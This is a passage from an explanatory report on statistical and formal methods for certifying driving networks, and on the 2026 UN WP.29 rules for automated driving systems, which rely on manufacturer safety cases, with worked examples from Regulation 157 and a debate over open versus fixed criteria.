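Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to image classifiers in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*. They add random noise to a picture many times and calculate a lower bound on how often the network gives its most frequent answer. For a compressed version of the network, they calculate an upper bound on how often it disagrees with the original on the same noisy pictures, and subtract this from the old lower bound to get a lower bound for the compressed network. The risks of error in the two bounds add up, so if each holds with 95% confidence, the result holds with at least 90% confidence.

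This was up to 4.1 times as fast as testing the compressed network from scratch, because a share close to zero takes fewer samples to estimate than one near a half. If the original network's share is already close to 100%, as it must be to meet a limit of one failure in 10,000, the method is no faster, and the program goes back to ordinary sampling. The average bounds on disagreement, from 1,000 noisy versions of each picture, were also between 0.6% and 1%, or 60 to 100 times that limit.

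The inequality is still useful for driving because engineers can compare two versions on unlabelled recordings, without knowing the right answer. If the versions behave alike in 30,000 independent encounters, they differ in at most about 1 in 10,000. Together with the old record, this limits the new version's failure rate to 2 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence. The developers must not have used these recordings for retraining, since the versions might agree on them more often than on other roads. If the new version brakes earlier, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened, so engineers need to test that encounter in a simulator or on a new drive.

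### Conformal prediction

A clean record gives a failure rate but no warning before a failure. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next error, regardless of how the predictor works. Engineers run the predictor on n recorded drives and note its error on each. The bound is the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Kapoor and colleagues used the same rule for one of their thresholds.

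If the drives are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error stays within the bound with a probability of at least 1 − α. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1).

A network can predict the satisfaction margin of an STL formula. Suppose the formula is "the distance is above 5 m throughout the next 3 s", and the error is the predicted margin minus the true margin. With 99 drives and α = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.8 m and the network predicts a margin of 1.5 m, the true margin is at least 0.7 m with 95% probability. A monitor can slow the car whenever the predicted margin falls below 0.8 m.

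The 95% is an average over all situations, so the bound may hold on every dry day and fail on most wet ones. It is also an average over all the sets of drives that engineers might have collected. With 9,999 drives, using the largest recorded error as the bound formally guarantees an average rate of larger errors of at most 1 in 10,000. But for about 37% of such sets, the true rate is above 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that for the set they have, engineers again need about 30,000 drives.

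Retraining the predictor makes the old errors invalid, but engineers can calculate new ones from the same recordings if they kept these out of the training. If they retrain the planner, the car drives differently, and the old recordings are no longer exchangeable with new drives. The same is true if the car moves to a rainier city. There are several ways to adjust the bound to changed conditions:

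- Reweighting: if rain made up 10% of the recordings and now makes up 40% of drives, each rainy recording counts four times and each dry one two thirds. This requires knowing the new proportions and assumes that nothing else has changed.
- A safety allowance: if the change can alter the probability of any event by at most d, the guarantee falls from 1 − α to no less than 1 − α − d. With d = 0.03, engineers who want 95% have to calculate the bound for 98%. They also have to justify the value of d.
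- Continuous correction: after each prediction, the program sets α to α + γ · (0.05 − m), where m is 1 if the bound failed and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, one failure makes the bound stricter by as much as 19 successes relax it, so over time about one prediction in 20 fails.

Continuous correction needs no assumption about the conditions, but it reacts only after a failure. This is acceptable for small errors in a predicted distance, but much less acceptable when a single failure can cause a collision.

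### Checking assumptions on the road

A proof holds only while its assumptions do, so a car can check them as it drives. Cheng and Yan's small car had a simple check, which recorded every image whose feature values fell outside the range D. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, proposes giving each assumption a monitor that outputs the probability that the assumption currently holds. Because the vehicle is proven safe when all the relevant assumptions hold, the probability that they all hold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe.

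The example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The proof always assumes that the vehicle started in a state the proof covers, moves as the model predicts and measures its position relative to the pipeline accurately. When the detector reports an obstacle, the proof also assumes that the obstacle is real and the measured distance accurate. When the detector reports nothing, the proof assumes that it has not missed an obstacle. The monitor checks only the assumptions relevant at the moment, which keeps it from being too cautious. However, the published formula swaps two of the assumptions, so it checks for false alarms when the detector reports nothing and for misses when it reports an obstacle.

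The probabilities are hard to combine because one murky sonar image can violate several assumptions at once. If five assumptions each have a 90% probability of holding, the probability that all five hold is 59% if they are independent, and at least 50% however they are related. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to learn the dependencies from data and simulations. Some of the probabilities come from the networks, so engineers would have to recalibrate them after every retraining.

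Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, apply a similar idea to approval. They propose a list of permitted uses, each tied to a context, which designers and regulators keep revising, in place of a single pass-or-fail test. Testing begins in the laboratory and in models, then moves to real sites under close control, where testers look for situations in which the system fails. It ends with monitored use under the permitted conditions. A system can move back to an earlier stage at any time. Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this approach to the way the American drug regulator first approves a medicine for limited uses.

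In an example from Bakirtzis and colleagues, a delivery drone has to land wherever it loses its radio connection, and could land on a delivery robot. They model this as a Markov decision process in which the probability of losing the connection is a parameter, so designers can set it higher for a city than for a suburb. If the risk in the city is too high, designers can exclude that use or allow landings only on certain roofs. A company could similarly limit a retrained driving network at first to roads for which the company has enough evidence. Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge that formal methods do not determine how much risk is acceptable, so designers and regulators have to decide that in each case.

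## The 2026 United Nations rules: a safety case in place of pass marks

Many governments set vehicle safety requirements together through WP.29, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations. In 2020 it set numerical limits for cars that automatically keep their lane on motorways. In June 2026 it adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. These rules rely mainly on a safety case that the manufacturer writes.

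### Regulation 157 and the vehicle that cuts in

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane and asks the driver to take over when necessary. It first applied to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Peter Wagner of the German Aerospace Centre finds that the regulation describes its requirements "in great detail", and he outlines how to program such a system for a traffic simulator.

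One requirement concerns a slower vehicle that cuts in. The car must avoid hitting it under certain conditions, two of which appear in the legal database Lexploria: the other vehicle keeps its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s before a reference point. This point is the moment when the vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. The third condition is that the time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed, is long enough at that moment:

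TTC > v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here v_rel is the closing speed. At 10 m/s, the right-hand side is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 s, which is a gap of 11.8 m. The gap shrinks by 3.5 m in the 0.35 s before the car brakes, and the car needs the other 8.3 m to lose 10 m/s at 6 m/s². The car must therefore avoid a collision if the gap is 15 m at the reference point, but the condition doesn't apply if the gap is 10 m. At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the limit rises to 2.02 s, or about 40 m.

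A tester can evaluate all of this from a trace, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a proposal to clarify the term "anticipated TTC" in the paragraph.

For situations without a formula, the car must protect people at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could. The UN text's annex on critical traffic scenarios describes such a driver. In its first model, the driver notices a cut-in once the other vehicle is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking, and reaches full braking of 0.774 g after a further 0.6 s. A crash that this driver would have avoided counts as preventable, and the car must avoid it too.

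At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the model driver needs about 21 m from first noticing the cut-in, 11.5 m before braking and 9.5 m while braking. A car at the limit of the formula may have only 19 m, because the gap can shrink by as little as 7.2 m between the first visible movement and the reference point, so the formula is slightly stricter than the model. A second model, added later, brakes gently in anticipation of danger. In simulations of 38 recorded near-crashes, one of the two models generally braked later than the real drivers had, so a car could match that model and still brake later than those drivers.

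### Two instruments with different legal force

WP.29 adopted the new rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two largely parallel texts, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, because WP.29's members belong to different treaties and certify vehicles in different ways.

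UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan. Most members require an authority to approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale, and they recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the vehicles covered by the regulation as cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles.

After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. It then applies to every member that has not declared that it disagrees or that it does not intend to apply the regulation on that date.

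Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement to which the United States and China belong. It binds manufacturers only after a country has put it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start adopting all or part of the text into its law, and to notify WP.29 in writing if it finds that it can't. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't adopt the text. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective. China's delegate said in January that her country's rules would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

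### What a manufacturer has to provide

A WP.29 working party approved a draft Global Technical Regulation in January 2026. According to Sidley, the draft requires a manufacturer first to describe the operational design domain, including the geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures that governs safety from development until after the vehicles are on the road. Internal and external auditors check these procedures periodically.

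The manufacturer then tests the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It has to show how far its simulations can be trusted, but it largely relies on its own reasoning to decide how many tests are enough. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on testing the fallback response, which brings a car to a safe state when it can't continue. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the proposal removed references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size and instead encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios.

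The safety case organises the results into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car stops for pedestrians at crossings in the rain. It could define this as at most one failure in 10,000 encounters and offer about 30,000 independent encounters without a failure as evidence. This definition is a probabilistic specification, and an authority can check the evidence against it, but the manufacturer chooses the limit of one in 10,000. For the learned components, the manufacturer can draw on standards such as ISO/PAS 8800, but these also leave the choice of such limits to the manufacturer.

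Authorities assess the evidence and can demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. Under another Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' list, assessors can choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it, and use the claims in the safety case as a guide. A proposal by the engineering association SAE requires the manufacturer to analyse the cause of any collision involving the ADS during testing. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer has to show before approval how it has dealt with the cause.

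After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and update its hazard analysis with what it learns. The vehicles record data on how the ADS performs, in a standard format that investigators can retrieve. Some reporting thresholds are exact because they refer to the triggers of the event data recorder, a device that stores data from around the time of a crash. To calculate failure rates from the reports, authorities would also need the number of encounters with the situation in question. The public record of Waymo's school-bus recall did not include that number.

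### Which requirements a tester can check

The January draft sets no quantitative performance limits for driving, according to Sidley. The table lists four requirements the firm quotes from the draft and what an engineer would have to add to each.

| Wording in the January draft | What a tester can check as written | What the manufacturer has to make exact |
|---|---|---|
| "provide immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when a user tries to activate a feature | whether feedback appears and is correct | how soon is "immediate" |
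| "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" | whether a collision occurred | when the ADS counts as its cause |
| "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task | whether the car responded to a given object | which objects are relevant, from what distance, and how many misses are acceptable |
| "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity" | whether the car braked or swerved | how to measure severity, and what counts as unavoidable |

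The first requirement needs only a time limit. For the second, one manufacturer could adopt the RSS definition of responsibility, while another could count every crash that a careful driver would have prevented by slowing down earlier. The same crash could then violate one company's specification and satisfy the other's. For the fourth, a manufacturer could measure the energy transferred to people's bodies, as in nuTonomy's rulebooks. The words "aim to" also mean a car can comply even if its attempt fails.

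The scope of such requirements depends on how their terms are defined. In May the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026). Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. The working party postponed the question, noting that an annex already describes animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

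According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the overall standard is that an ADS must be "free from unreasonable safety risk" and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither requirement has a numerical threshold. Under SAE's proposed guidance, a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity present an unreasonable risk within the operational design domain. Manufacturers can tell from this that they should measure frequency and severity, but not how much is too much, because the definition is circular.

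Regulation 157 supplies model drivers, but for the new rules the United Kingdom proposed in May that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Under a version discussed in July, no single approach is presumed better and manufacturers may combine several, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary. One company could show that its car avoids every crash a model driver avoids, while another could show that its cars have fewer injury crashes per million kilometres than local drivers. The second comparison is easier to pass if the local figures include drunk drivers. Under the guidance, manufacturers should therefore select and process such data appropriately, but deciding what is appropriate also requires judgement.

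### When the software changes

The safety management system covers the vehicle's whole life, so the manufacturer also has to manage updates under it. If retraining a network makes part of the evidence out of date, the manufacturer has to revise the safety case before it supports its claims again.

Approval under the 1958 agreement adds an outside check, because regulations of this kind ordinarily require a manufacturer to report changes to an approved vehicle type, and the authority then decides whether to extend the approval or require more tests. UN Regulation 156 separately requires manufacturers to have a process for determining whether a software update affects an approved system. Neither rule specifies how much retraining would require a new assessment. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group listed "system updates and thresholds" as a topic for later.

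In October the Netherlands proposed an AI management system for car makers, with procedures for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the proposal is meant to avoid re-approving every model update. Authorities would check how a company retrains its networks, which is practical if the networks change every few weeks. But good procedures alone do not limit a new network's failure rate, so authorities would also have to require new tests or a comparison with the old version.

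### For and against leaving the criteria open

Supporters of the new approach can point to weaknesses in fixed tests. When the EU drafted a list of tests for fully automated vehicles in 2022, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the list dealt mainly with other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) objected that fixed limits on time to collision could be excessive. Developers may also be tempted to train for a known test. They can generate thousands of simulated versions of a track test and train a network until it passes, without making the network much safer in other situations.

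These are good arguments against relying on a short list of tests, but weaker ones against exact requirements. The cut-in condition in Regulation 157 covers every combination of gap and closing speed above its limit. A developer who trains a network to meet the condition throughout that range has taught the network to avoid those collisions. But few situations in a town can be reduced to a gap and a closing speed. A formula for a child between parked cars would have to state what the automated vehicle can detect and how the child might move.

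The case for common limits is that authorities otherwise have no shared measure. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) called for "minimum performance standards" as part of the foundation for American rules on automated vehicles. Without such standards, an authority can find a safety case well argued and still be unable to tell whether the car is safer than a competitor's. Two authorities could also reach different verdicts on the same evidence, even though members of the 1958 agreement must recognise each other's approvals.

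The gap extends to the assessment procedure. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom found in September that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific assessment provision and some assessment provisions have no corresponding requirement. The UK asked whether to align the assessment chapter with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it.

Combining the two approaches seems better than using either alone. Authorities could set exact minimum conditions where the relevant quantities can be measured, as with cut-ins on motorways, and require a safety case for everything else. For the most serious failures, they could also set the acceptable rate themselves and leave the manufacturer to show that its car stays below that rate.

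### Reactions and work since June

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the rules as a way to avoid fragmented national approaches. In *Shaping the standard* (2026), the European suppliers' association CLEPA welcomes the rules' neutrality between technologies but warns that excessive duties to store data would raise costs and complicate vehicles. Storing too little data, however, would make it harder for authorities to check a safety case against what happens on the road. The international motoring federation, the FIA, describes the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as a beginning and not as "definitive validation" of the technology.

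The working groups have since been preparing a guidance document that explains the requirements without adding new ones. WP.29 is due to adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October the European Commission also presented research on safety indicators that could be used across manufacturers. The study tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, using American recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time, and time to collision did so 83.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Such measures are useful for spotting trends in a fleet but too imprecise for a pass mark.

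Other proposals concern duties that the first version left incomplete. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the Commission wants manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. The United Kingdom has asked what a car should do when it expects remote support and doesn't get it. It has also examined whether a supplier could have an ADS approved separately from the vehicle, and found that the requirements would be hard to divide between the supplier and the vehicle manufacturer.

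In the United States, NHTSA opened a consultation on 31 July about updating its voluntary guidance. The update could include chapters on safety cases, work zones and compliance with the laws of different states. NHTSA is accepting comments until July 2027.

Japan has asked the UN group to consider end-to-end driving networks, because their decisions are hard to inspect or reproduce and the causes of their accidents are hard to trace. Japan suggests first identifying the problems, then discussing whether such networks need separate requirements, and only then amending the rules. The group's second phase runs until January 2029, when its draft amendments are due.
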